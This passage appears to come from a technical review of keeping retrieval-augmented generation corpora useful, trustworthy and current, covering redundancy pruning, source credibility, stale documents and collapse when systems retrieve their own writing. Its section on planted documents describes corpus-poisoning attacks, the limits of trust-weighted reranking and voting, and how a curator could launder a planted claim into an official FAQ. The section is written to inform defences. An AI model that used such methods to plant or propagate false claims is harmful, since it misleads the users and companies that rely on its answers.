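Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also report F1 separately for personal conversations (0.482) and professional ones (0.338), which casts doubt on the main score of 0.583. The two groups together make up the same 225 test items, and the F1 of a whole set always lies between the F1 of its two parts, so the main score cannot come from the same calculation. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

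### Removing what is redundant

A passage can duplicate another document, or it can duplicate information the model can already produce without retrieval. The first case is easier because removing a true duplicate leaves another copy of the fact in the collection. Cutting documents into overlapping chunks creates a lot of repetition. In *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026) shrank the index by about 25% to 36% by comparing the names of people, places and organisations in the chunks, and retrieval quality changed little.

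Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed the second kind in *Zero-RAG*. They argue that large models have learned much of Wikipedia in training, so a system that searches Wikipedia spends time fetching facts the model could have supplied. Zero-RAG has four parts.

To compute a sentence's **Mastery-Score**, a language model turns the sentence into several questions with short answers. The answering model then tries them without any documents, and the score is the share it gets exactly right, from 0 to 1. For example, the team derived four questions about the person, the year and the title from "Queen Victoria became Empress of India in 1876". Llama 3 70B got all four right, so the sentence scored 1.

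**The learned pruner.** Wikipedia came to 138 million sentences, too many to test this way. The team scored a sample and trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict the score from the sentence alone. The system then ranks all the sentences and removes the best-known ones, up to a chosen share. (The paper's formulas state this rule in both directions, but the example and the appendix's explanation fit the version given here.)

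**The query router.** A classifier judges whether the model can answer a question unaided. If so, the system skips the search.

In noise-tolerant tuning, the team trained the answering model further on questions paired with relevant passages, irrelevant passages or no passages. This was meant to teach the model to use its own knowledge when a sentence it would have retrieved has been removed and the search returns unrelated text instead.

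Removing 30% of the sentences cut the average search time by about a fifth, from 12.3 to 9.7 seconds. The table gives the share of exact answers for Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of questions.

| Set-up | PopQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.3% | 46.2% | 81.4% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary RAG, full corpus | 16.4% | 43.4% | 79.3% | 50.7% |
| Tuned model, full corpus, no router | 38.9% | 49.1% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
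| Zero-RAG, full corpus | 35.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 63.7% |
| Zero-RAG, 30% removed | 34.8% | 48.5% | 82.4% | 60.4% |
| Zero-RAG, 70% removed | 32.9% | 46.2% | 82.1% | 56.3% |

Removing 30% of the corpus lowered every score by 0.3 to 3.3 points compared with the same system using its full corpus. Luo and colleagues say that pruning does not compromise performance, which holds against ordinary RAG, but the improvement there comes from the tuning and the router. The tuned model that always searched the full corpus beat the pruned system on three of the four datasets. Smaller models lose more. Llama 3 8B dropped by 2.4 to 5.5 points, and on HotpotQA and TriviaQA the pruned system did slightly worse than the original 8B model with no documents.

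Luo and colleagues also claim that redundant passages do harm. When they took questions the model could already answer and added the passage containing the answer, accuracy fell by about 20 points. Choosing only those questions exaggerates the harm, because accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found at most a slight decline in a similar comparison that used passages people had marked as relevant. The main reason to remove known facts is therefore speed.

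### What goes missing with a known fact

Suppose the support team's corpus includes the consumer protection act, and the model can recite its main rules. Zero-RAG's logic implies that the act should be removed. The chatbot might answer as well as before, but it could no longer show the customer the clause. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure, which gives a passage no credit if the model already knew the answer, even though the passage might still serve as a citation.

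The team would also lose a way to correct the model. When the legislature amends the act, the model still has the old rule in its weights. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment on world leaders, replacing the index was enough to change most of the answers. But somebody has to add the new text to the corpus, and if the act has been removed, nobody may notice that a document needs replacing. The router makes this worse because it can skip the search for questions the model used to answer correctly.

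Finally, a Mastery-Score applies only to the model it was computed for, because models differ in what they have learned. A team that switched to a smaller or cheaper model would have to score everything again, including the sentences it had removed. Moving those sentences from the search index to an archive would keep them available for rescoring and still make search faster. Luo and colleagues tested only Wikipedia, and removing text from a company's internal documents would help less, because a model has rarely seen them in training.

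### How well do models judge sources?

A useful and original document may still be wrong, and usefulness scores don't measure accuracy. One alternative is to judge a document by its source, which models can do fairly well for well-known publishers. *NewsBench* (2026) compares an AI judge, working from a written rubric, with expert ratings of news sources. The judge's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.95 for identifying whether a source is state-controlled and 0.75 for placing it in one of six quality tiers. The experts agreed well with each other on the tiers, with a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

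Such scores measure agreement with a professional standard. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images and text treat eight news outlets, warns that the rating service it used for comparison is contested and centred on the English-speaking world. But no public rating exists for a company's internal documents, such as a sales team's draft or a contractor's notes, so the company has to tell the curator whose documents to trust.

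A model may also be able to identify the better source and still not act on it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two contradictory tables about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was right. They then named invented sources for the tables and measured how far the probability of each answer moved. Across 7,440 such pairs, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

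When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers mostly matched this behaviour. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible and followed the other when the two conflicted. A team that tests its curator only by asking it to rate sources would miss these cases.

### Planted documents

Judging sources matters most when somebody deliberately adds a false document so that the system will repeat it. Studies of such attacks have found that false documents can change answers even when they make up a very small share of the corpus. The model receives only the top few passages, which are ranked without regard to whether they are true, so one false document in a million can still be among the top five. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) found that only about 4% of the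 128 highly cited RAG studies it reviewed were mainly about security.

The defence that needs the least computation multiplies each document's search score by a trust level for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) used 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A planted AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.27, so it ranks below a journal article with a similarity of only 0.5, which scores 0.475. The method adds one multiplication per candidate and requires a longer list of candidates.

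A test of this used 120 health documents, 10 of them planted, and looked at the top five results for each of ten questions. The share of relevant documents in those results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted ones fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 of the 50 results to 14). The number of planted documents fell for four questions and rose for two, and every question still had at least one. The ranking always returns five documents, so a low score probably doesn't keep a document out when the corpus has few better ones on the topic. A minimum score might keep it out, but could leave some questions without evidence.

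The test was small, and it favoured the defence because every planted document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-written. The researchers found that documents with false labels were harder to suppress. The protection from trust levels therefore depends on how reliably the labels are assigned, and a curator that accepts a document's own description of its origin loses this protection.

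In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect how it treats the rest. A system can instead have the model answer from each passage separately and then take the most common answer, which limits a single planted document to one vote. Ten passages then require about ten model calls instead of one. The method suits short factual answers better than questions that combine facts from several passages, where no single passage leads to the right answer.

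Lyu and colleagues used this kind of vote throughout, so their experiment with damaged data gives some idea of its limits. When they replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 40% of the web pages, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 27.0% despite the vote. Removing the sources with low importance scores raised it to 33.5%. The sources in this test ranged from clean to 80% damaged, so they differed enough for the scores to separate them. The errors were also random, whereas planted documents are likely to agree on the same false answer, which is harder for a vote to overcome.

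Counting each source once and giving reliable sources more weight should help. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes this and estimates reliability by comparing answers from different sources to a set of test questions, without manual fact-checking. But agreement is weak evidence if the sources have copied from one another, and a curated corpus contains many documents that a single curator wrote.

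**Tracing a bad answer.** Once a user reports a false answer, the team needs to find the document behind it. It can rerun the question without each passage in turn, which takes one run per passage. But if two passages make the same false claim, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, a problem that also affects usefulness scores. The credits of Patel and colleagues avoid this problem, and they suit the task because they measure support for the answer the system actually gave. With $m$ passages and $n$ key points, the model has to judge $m \times n$ pairs, which it can do in as few as $m$ or $n$ calls. A high credit shows only that a document supports the false claim, so someone still has to work out whether the document was planted, out of date or mistaken. The credits' close match with human annotators was also for relevant documents, not the sources of errors.

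### When the curator repeats a planted claim

These defences all depend on knowing where a passage came from. Suppose the curator admits a planted page containing the claim that customers have 90 days to ask for a refund. The page has a low trust level and rarely reaches the prompt. Later the curator reads the page while updating the FAQ and writes "Customers have 90 days to request a refund" without naming the source.

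The claim is now in a document that looks official. If derived documents get the same trust level as the company's own material, so does the false claim. If the company labels them all as AI-generated, as the scale in the health test would, every correct FAQ entry gets the lowest trust level. A vote counts the claim twice, once for the page and once for the FAQ. Tracing the bad answer leads to the FAQ, which doesn't refer to the planted page, and deleting the page doesn't change the FAQ. A search for the page's wording may also miss the copy, because the curator has rephrased it.

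Repetition also affects the model that reads the passages. In another experiment, Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government source and two copies of a conflicting table from a social media user. The second copy added no evidence, but it shifted the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now preferred the user's version. Models preferred repeated claims even when those claims had no source, like the sentence in the FAQ. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference. Further training of one small model, combined with such an instruction, cut the effect by 78% to 79%. The experiment used exact copies in short prompts and no curator, so a paraphrase in a real corpus could have a smaller effect.

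The same study suggests a safer way to write derived documents. When two social media users made the same claim in separate tables, the models chose it over the government's. When both names appeared above a single table, the shift was about 6 points instead of 34, and the models still chose the government's version. A curator that merges matching claims into one passage and names every source would therefore give a planted claim much less of an advantage than a curator that adds another unsigned copy.

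## Can it tell when a document is out of date?

Unlike a planted page, a stale document was true when it was written, and it may well come from the company's own lawyers, so neither an admission gate nor a trust level for its source will catch it. A curator usually has to compare the document with something newer to notice the problem.

### Explicit and implicit replacement

Sometimes the newer text says outright that the old one no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit invalidation and gives typical phrases such as "I no longer" and "actually, I now". The paper studies memory stores, so its examples are about people. A user who once told an assistant they live in Seattle might later say "I moved out of Seattle".

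The same user might instead mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. That also makes the Seattle note false, but only implicitly, because the new message doesn't refer to Seattle. Chao and colleagues call this a co-referential conflict, since both statements are about where the user lives. In a harder case, which they call a propagated conflict, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. An assistant needs some common sense to work out that it shouldn't plan a bike ride for the next morning.

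Company documents go out of date in the same ways. A notice that reads "This policy replaces the 30-day refund rule" is an explicit replacement. If a new checkout page gives customers 14 days to get a refund, the replacement is implicit. And if the company ends its contract with a courier, the help page that sends customers to that courier's shops becomes wrong, even though nobody has written anything new about returns. A curator that compares each new notice only with similar documents will probably miss that help page.

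### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues used language models to write 400 implicit conflicts, 200 of each kind. One model invented a user and a statement about a lasting fact on one of 104 topics, such as commuting, diet and marital status. Another wrote a later statement that made the first one false without negating it. After an automatic check, at least one of the researchers reviewed each case and could edit it, move it to the other kind, or reject it, for instance because the two facts were too loosely linked. The team then placed each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and kept out any other conversation that touched on the same fact.

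Each case comes with three questions. For the cyclist with the broken leg, they would be roughly these:

- **Direct question.** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise.** Since the user enjoys their daily bike commute, can you recommend a scenic route for tomorrow?
- **Everyday task.** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning. How should I get there?

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini.

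| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
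| LightMem (memory system) | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMEM (the team's own memory system) | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The seven other systems scored between 2.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 14.6% (Qwen3.5 9B). Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

The low scores on false premises are the most worrying for a support team, because customers' questions often contain assumptions. A customer who asks "I bought this 25 days ago, how do I send it back for a refund?" is assuming that the 30-day rule applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognised a co-referential change when asked directly, but it failed 70% of the questions based on the old fact.

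Some of the propagated cases are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The system is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday. A curator that retired documents on evidence this weak would remove many that were still correct.

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at where LightMem went wrong. Its search returned the new statement for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but even when it did, LightMem failed 99% of the false-premise questions. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new statement. In 60.5% of cases, the old statement was among the three notes it compared with the new one, but it usually missed the conflict, judging only 3.3% of those old notes to need an update.

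CUPMEM makes this decision in more explicit steps. When a message reports a change, the system identifies other areas of the user's life that the change might affect, so an injury leads it to check notes about transport. A model then keeps each old note it finds, replaces it, marks it as stale, or records that the current state is unknown. The last option suits the cyclist, since the broken leg rules out the bike but leaves unclear how they now get to work. When the user asks a question, the system checks the question's premise against these marks.

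This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday tasks. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of ten areas of personal life, so a company would have to draw up its own list of what depends on what. It cost about $0.37 per case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### Why search returns the old version

Ordinary search doesn't favour the current version, even when nobody doubts which one it is. If a corpus contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", both match a question about Sagan's current team equally well.

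Murshed designed StaleBench, the benchmark that compared the two releases of Mem0, to isolate this problem. It uses 892 facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, taken from Wikidata, a public database that records the years in which a fact was true. The store receives the versions in order, and a question then names the person or organisation but not the answer. Wikidata determines which version is current, so the marking doesn't depend on any system's search scores. On the 468 facts that Murshed set aside for testing, a store that kept everything and ranked by similarity put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

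The next table compares several fixes. The answers come from Qwen2.5 14B, which received the top five statements.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Old and current both in top five | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, years shown | Statements stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% | 995 |
| Same, but put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 95.7% | 995 |
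| Overwrite the closest statement if it is similar enough | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% | 92.9% | 513 |
| Overwrite when the subject's name matches | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 467 |
| Keep everything, look up the subject, newest first | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 98.3% | 995 |
| Look up the subject and also overwrite | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 464 |

Sorting by date doubled the share of questions for which the current version came first, but Qwen's answers got worse. The prompt still included the old statement and didn't indicate which of the two was newer. When Murshed reversed the order of the five statements, sorting by date improved the answers, so the result depended on an arbitrary detail of the prompt.

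The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both methods returned the same statement first for every question and differed only in whether old versions filled the places below it. When statements were shown without dates, Qwen scored 65.6 points lower with the old versions present, and GLM-4.6, a larger model, scored 29.5 points lower. A team that checked only whether its search found the right document would have rated the two methods equal. Showing the year on each statement, which greatly helps a plain store, also closed this gap for Qwen and nearly closed it for GLM-4.6, but it works only if the dates are reliable.

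Overwriting only works if the system recognises that two statements are about the same thing. Matching exact names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later statements used a short form such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The similarity rule fell to 51.3%. A more tolerant name matcher, applied to both the stored statements and the questions, reached 83.1%, but it was given a list of exactly the 468 subjects to choose from. A company has the same problem when one department writes "refund period" and another writes "returns window".

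Murshed also scrambled the dates while leaving the order of arrival intact. Sorting by date dropped from 92.5% to 48.4%. Overwriting was unaffected because it always keeps whatever came last. Scrambling the order of arrival had the opposite effect, with overwriting by name falling from 97.2% to 47.2%. Documents could easily arrive out of order in practice. If somebody uploads a folder of old policies to complete the records, a curator that goes by order of arrival will replace the current refund rule with an old one.

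### When the model has both versions

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one obsolete statement does when the model also has its replacement. They used FactConsolidation, a test made of numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. Many of the newer facts are invented. For example, one statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it, so Kyd counts as the correct answer.

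Researchers gave each model 74 questions, each with four statements: the newest fact and three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact. The prompt stated that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, while the newer and larger Qwen3 14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 answers that changed from right to wrong, the model chose the old value.

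Retrieving more text didn't help either. As the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the newest fact. With a longer history, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

These results look much worse than Murshed's, where a model of similar age answered over 95% of questions correctly once it was given the years. The most likely reason is that Poikarayil and colleagues' old facts are often true in the real world, so the model's own knowledge supported them. Without the store, Murshed's Qwen model answered only 8.8% of the questions correctly. A company's internal refund rule is probably more like Murshed's facts. An amended consumer law is probably more like the Figaro case, because the model learned the old version in training.

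*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examined the effect of model size more systematically, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, the model has to book a meeting room, and an old note lists Room A, but the correct room is now Room B. The table gives the share of answers that followed the old note.

| What the model sees | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
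|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old note | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Old and current notes side by side | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| An old note and an official calendar | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the old note made to look as current as possible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The result in the first row is expected, since the model had no other information. In the next two rows, the larger models did what we would hope. The last row shows the reverse, with the largest model following the false note every time. Dating the old note only one day later than the calendar entry produced most of the effect. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models read dates more accurately and therefore follow a wrong date more reliably. They found a similar effect of dates in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

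Labelling every item with its source and date raised accuracy to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the old item beforehand brought all four to at least 95%. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect. The problem extends beyond agents' memories, because the smallest model followed the same wrong item twice as often when it was labelled "document" instead of "memory". All these models are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make the same mistake.

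### Judgement or fixed rules

If the dates are reliable, a program can compare them without a model. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) also used FactConsolidation to test how much this helps. They first released the paper as *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the revised version has a more modest conclusion. Every method used GPT-4o-mini and the same ten retrieved statements.

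| Method | Average over four history lengths | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from having the model list the candidates before choosing among them. Once it had a clean list, it usually picked the right one itself. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may account for part of the difference. Code still has the advantage of making the same decision every time and leaving a record somebody can check.

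A rule that always returns the newest value can't answer a question about an earlier one, though. On 45 questions from LongMemEval about facts that had changed, the rule-based method got 26 right and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. One question the rule-based method missed asked for the user's previous status.

Rules that rely on dates can go wrong, just as models can. In Hu and Ramachandran's last test, always choosing the newest date would have given the wrong room every time. A refund policy published on 1 June may not take effect until 1 July, and a draft that the sales team saved yesterday doesn't replace the policy that the legal department signed last year. A company's rule therefore needs to use the date a document takes effect and specify who may replace which documents. Code is well suited to applying such a rule, while the model looks for documents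 that might conflict.

Many contradictions aren't updates. *MemConflict* (2026), another benchmark for agent memory, separates updates from statements that can't both be right and from preferences that hold under different conditions. A 14-day rule for software and a 30-day rule for hardware may look like two versions of one policy, but both can be current.

If nothing shows which of two conflicting statements is right, the curator can record the disagreement and wait for more evidence. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports place an object in different locations, with no sign of which is newer or more reliable, and a later check resolves the conflict. A system that stored both reports as contested, and then recorded the result of the check, answered 97.9% of the later questions correctly. A plain store detected the conflict nearly as often but answered only 57.1% correctly after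 the check, because it had to resolve the conflict again for each question.

### Overwriting, marking and archiving

Once the curator knows that the 14-day policy has replaced the 30-day one, it can do one of three things with the old text.

| Method | What happens to the 30-day policy | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The new text takes its place and no copy remains | The old rule can't reach the prompt | A mistaken replacement is permanent |
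| Mark as superseded | It stays in the search index with an end date | The system can answer questions about the past | The mark is useless if search ignores it |
| Archive | It moves to a store that ordinary search doesn't cover | Everyday answers are free of it, and staff can restore it | Questions about the past need a separate search |

Overwriting gave the best results in StaleBench when the model saw no dates, and it halved the size of the store. But Murshed warns that "a false merge is unrecoverable". If the curator wrongly treats two facts as versions of one and deletes the older, the deleted fact can't be restored. For example, if it mistakes the 14-day software rule for a new version of the hardware rule, it deletes the hardware rule and leaves no contradiction for a later check to find.

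Murshed rebuilt and tested ERASE, a published method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen model, the system also deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13.3% of the questions the search results contained no version of the fact.

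Marking outdated facts is safer, but only if the rest of the system uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts in a graph, correctly marked most superseded facts as no longer valid. But its standard search didn't use the marks, and it ranked the current version first for 34.7% of questions, a lower share than with a plain store. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, the share rose to 83.3%.

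*FadeMem* (2026) proposes something in between, in which a contradicted memory loses strength without disappearing. The system multiplies the old memory's strength by

$$\exp\left(-\rho \cdot \min\left(\frac{\Delta t}{W},\, 1\right)\right)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between the two memories, $W$ is a fixed number of days and $\rho$ sets how strong the effect is. A long gap therefore weakens the old memory more than a short one. This seems wrong for company policies. If the legal department corrects a mistake the day after publication, $\Delta t$ is tiny and the mistaken version keeps nearly all its strength.

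For some questions, the user needs the history. A customer who bought a laptop before the change may still have 30 days to return it, and a staff member handling a complaint has to know what the policy said in March. Murshed names audits, compliance and contested claims about a person as cases where overwriting is the wrong choice. In the LEDGER test, overwriting left Mem0 unable to answer most questions about earlier dates.

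For raw sources, I would therefore archive old versions with the dates they were valid and limit everyday search to current ones, much as LinkedIn's pipeline does. Overwriting makes more sense for derived documents, because the curator can rewrite them from the sources, as long as it can identify the pages that depend on the changed policy. The company may still want to keep dated copies of its FAQ in case a customer claims that it promised them 30 days.

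## What happens when a system retrieves text that it wrote?

Every page a curator writes competes with its sources for limited space in the prompt. If the support team's FAQ matches customers' questions better than the policy file does, the chatbot will mostly answer from the FAQ. If the curator then saves those answers as new pages, the chatbot will answer from them too. This can cause problems even when every page is accurate, because the system retrieves less and less of what anyone else wrote.

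### The Spiral of Silence

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They named the paper after a theory of public opinion in which people who fear isolation keep their views to themselves, which makes the dominant view look stronger. The equivalent in the simulation is that search stops returning human-written texts.

The team began with a corpus of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, first answered every question without retrieving any documents, and the team added these answers to the corpus. After that, a search program fetched five documents for each question, the models wrote new answers from them, and the team added those answers too. A script deleted phrases such as "As an AI language model" that would have identified the text as AI-written. The simulation ran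 for ten rounds and added 4,000 documents in each.

The table shows how much of the top five results was model-written after the first batch. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, while Contriever and BGE compare meanings.

| Search method | Natural Questions | WebQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.1% | 19.6% | 57.6% | 23.9% |
| BM25, then re-ordered by a model (MonoT5) | 66.2% | 55.8% | 83.0% | 47.1% |
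| Contriever | 72.8% | 75.2% | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| BGE | 80.7% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the search models may be biased towards model-written text, or that this text may really be more relevant. The second explanation is plausible because each model-written document was written to answer the exact question used in the search, like an FAQ entry, whereas each human-written passage was written for some other purpose and happened to contain the answer, as a policy file might.

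After ten rounds, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written on each of the four sets. The experiment's design partly explains this, because by then the corpus held about 50 model-written documents for every question, enough to fill the whole list, and nobody had added new human writing.

The models' answers stayed about as accurate even though search got worse. Between the first and last rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. Accuracy held steady because, by then, nearly all of the top five results contained the correct answer for questions the models got right, while almost none did for questions they got wrong. In early rounds, a question the models got wrong often still had a correct document among its results, so a later attempt could succeed. Once the models' own wrong answers had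 pushed that document down, fewer than 1% of questions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, between one round and the next.

A support team that tracked only average accuracy would therefore notice nothing. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they can't return opened software. Each saved copy of that answer pushes the relevant policy clause further down the results, until the chatbot no longer retrieves it.

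Better models didn't prevent this. In another run, Chen and colleagues added larger models in later rounds, starting with one of 0.5 billion parameters and ending with GPT-3.5 and models of 13 and 14 billion. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but human-written text fell from 77.7% of BM25's top five results to 5.8%, even though BM25 had shown the least bias toward model-written text at the start.

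### Retraining and retrieval

A similar problem was already known from training. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that a model repeatedly trained on its own output loses variety, and that its text eventually stops resembling the original data. This is called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that you never get a 2. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2 again.

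In RAG collapse, a model's answers narrow because the documents in its prompt have changed, while its weights stay the same. A team can therefore undo the collapse by removing the pages the system wrote and restoring the original sources, provided it has kept those sources and knows which pages to remove. Collapse caused by retraining a model on its own output is harder to undo, because that output has already changed the weights.

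On the other hand, Druck and Smith point out that the effect could be stronger in retrieval than in training. One more article hardly matters in a training set that covers a large part of the internet, but a prompt may contain only ten documents, which makes one article a tenth of the evidence.

### The RAG Collapse experiments

Druck and Smith published their study in August 2026. They work at Graphite, a company that advises businesses on how to appear more often in AI search results. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* presents the same experiments for a general audience. The study used 1,019 questions of two kinds. Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" Editorial questions are more open, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?" For each question, Druck and Smith collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's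 AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

In every round, a model answered the question ten times from the current set of sources. It then expanded one or more of these answers into an online article, with instructions not to change the answer. The three designs differ in what happened to the articles.

| Design | What the model's articles did | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Ten new articles took the place of all the sources in every round | 10 |
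| Replace One | One new article took the place of one original source in each round, until none was left | 20 |
| Search | One new article joined a pool that kept all the originals, and search chose ten passages from the pool | 30 |

Search is the most realistic of the three, because the articles are ranked against the original pages before any reach the model. It is also the closest to what happens when a company saves its chatbot's answers alongside its policy files.

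Druck and Smith count an entity question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round name exactly the same things. They count an editorial question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judges all ten pairs of answers it compares to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles, and in the last round.

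| Design | Model | Entity questions, first → last round | Editorial questions, first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 21.1% → 94.7% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% → 91.7% | 11.1% → 97.8% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% → 80.0% | 6.7% → 68.9% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% → 77.2% | 31.6% → 75.4% |
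| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% → 73.9% | 7.8% → 83.3% |

Search, in the last row, covers 844 questions and the other rows about 100 to 160 each, so Search accounts for nearly two thirds of all the simulations. About 75% of the Search simulations collapsed. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding any of the model's articles, and the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

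Gemini 3 Pro collapsed less often than the other two models, but the difference may not be real, since most of the confidence intervals overlap on just the questions all three models answered. Gemini and Claude also started from Google's sources, while GPT-5.2 Chat started from ChatGPT's.

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site for live video.) At first GPT-5.2 gave ten different lists. By the fifth round of Replace One, all ten answers named the same streamers. They included one who had been in half of the original answers, but not Ninja, whom the original answers had often mentioned. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, a different set of names remained each time.

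The final list therefore depends partly on luck. Names that appeared in few of the first answers were the most likely to disappear, but even those in all ten disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time. For a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* was in every first-round answer but in none of the last-round answers. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things collapsed less often, although the correlations were modest.

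### Why one article has so much influence

The speed of the collapse surprised Druck and Smith. In Replace One, after the model's first article had replaced a single source, 22.8% of entity questions collapsed in the next round. In Replace All, where the model's articles had replaced every source, 28.7% collapsed, so replacing one source caused about four-fifths as many collapses in that round as replacing all of them.

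The researchers looked at which sources the model cited in that second round, and used GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to classify the original web pages as human-written or AI-written. The citation rate was 7.4% for the human-written pages, 9.4% for the AI-written pages, and 38.9% for articles the model had written itself. AI-written text in general doesn't seem to be the cause of the collapse, because GPTZero classified about 40% of the original pages as AI-written, but only 3% of the entity questions had collapsed at the start.

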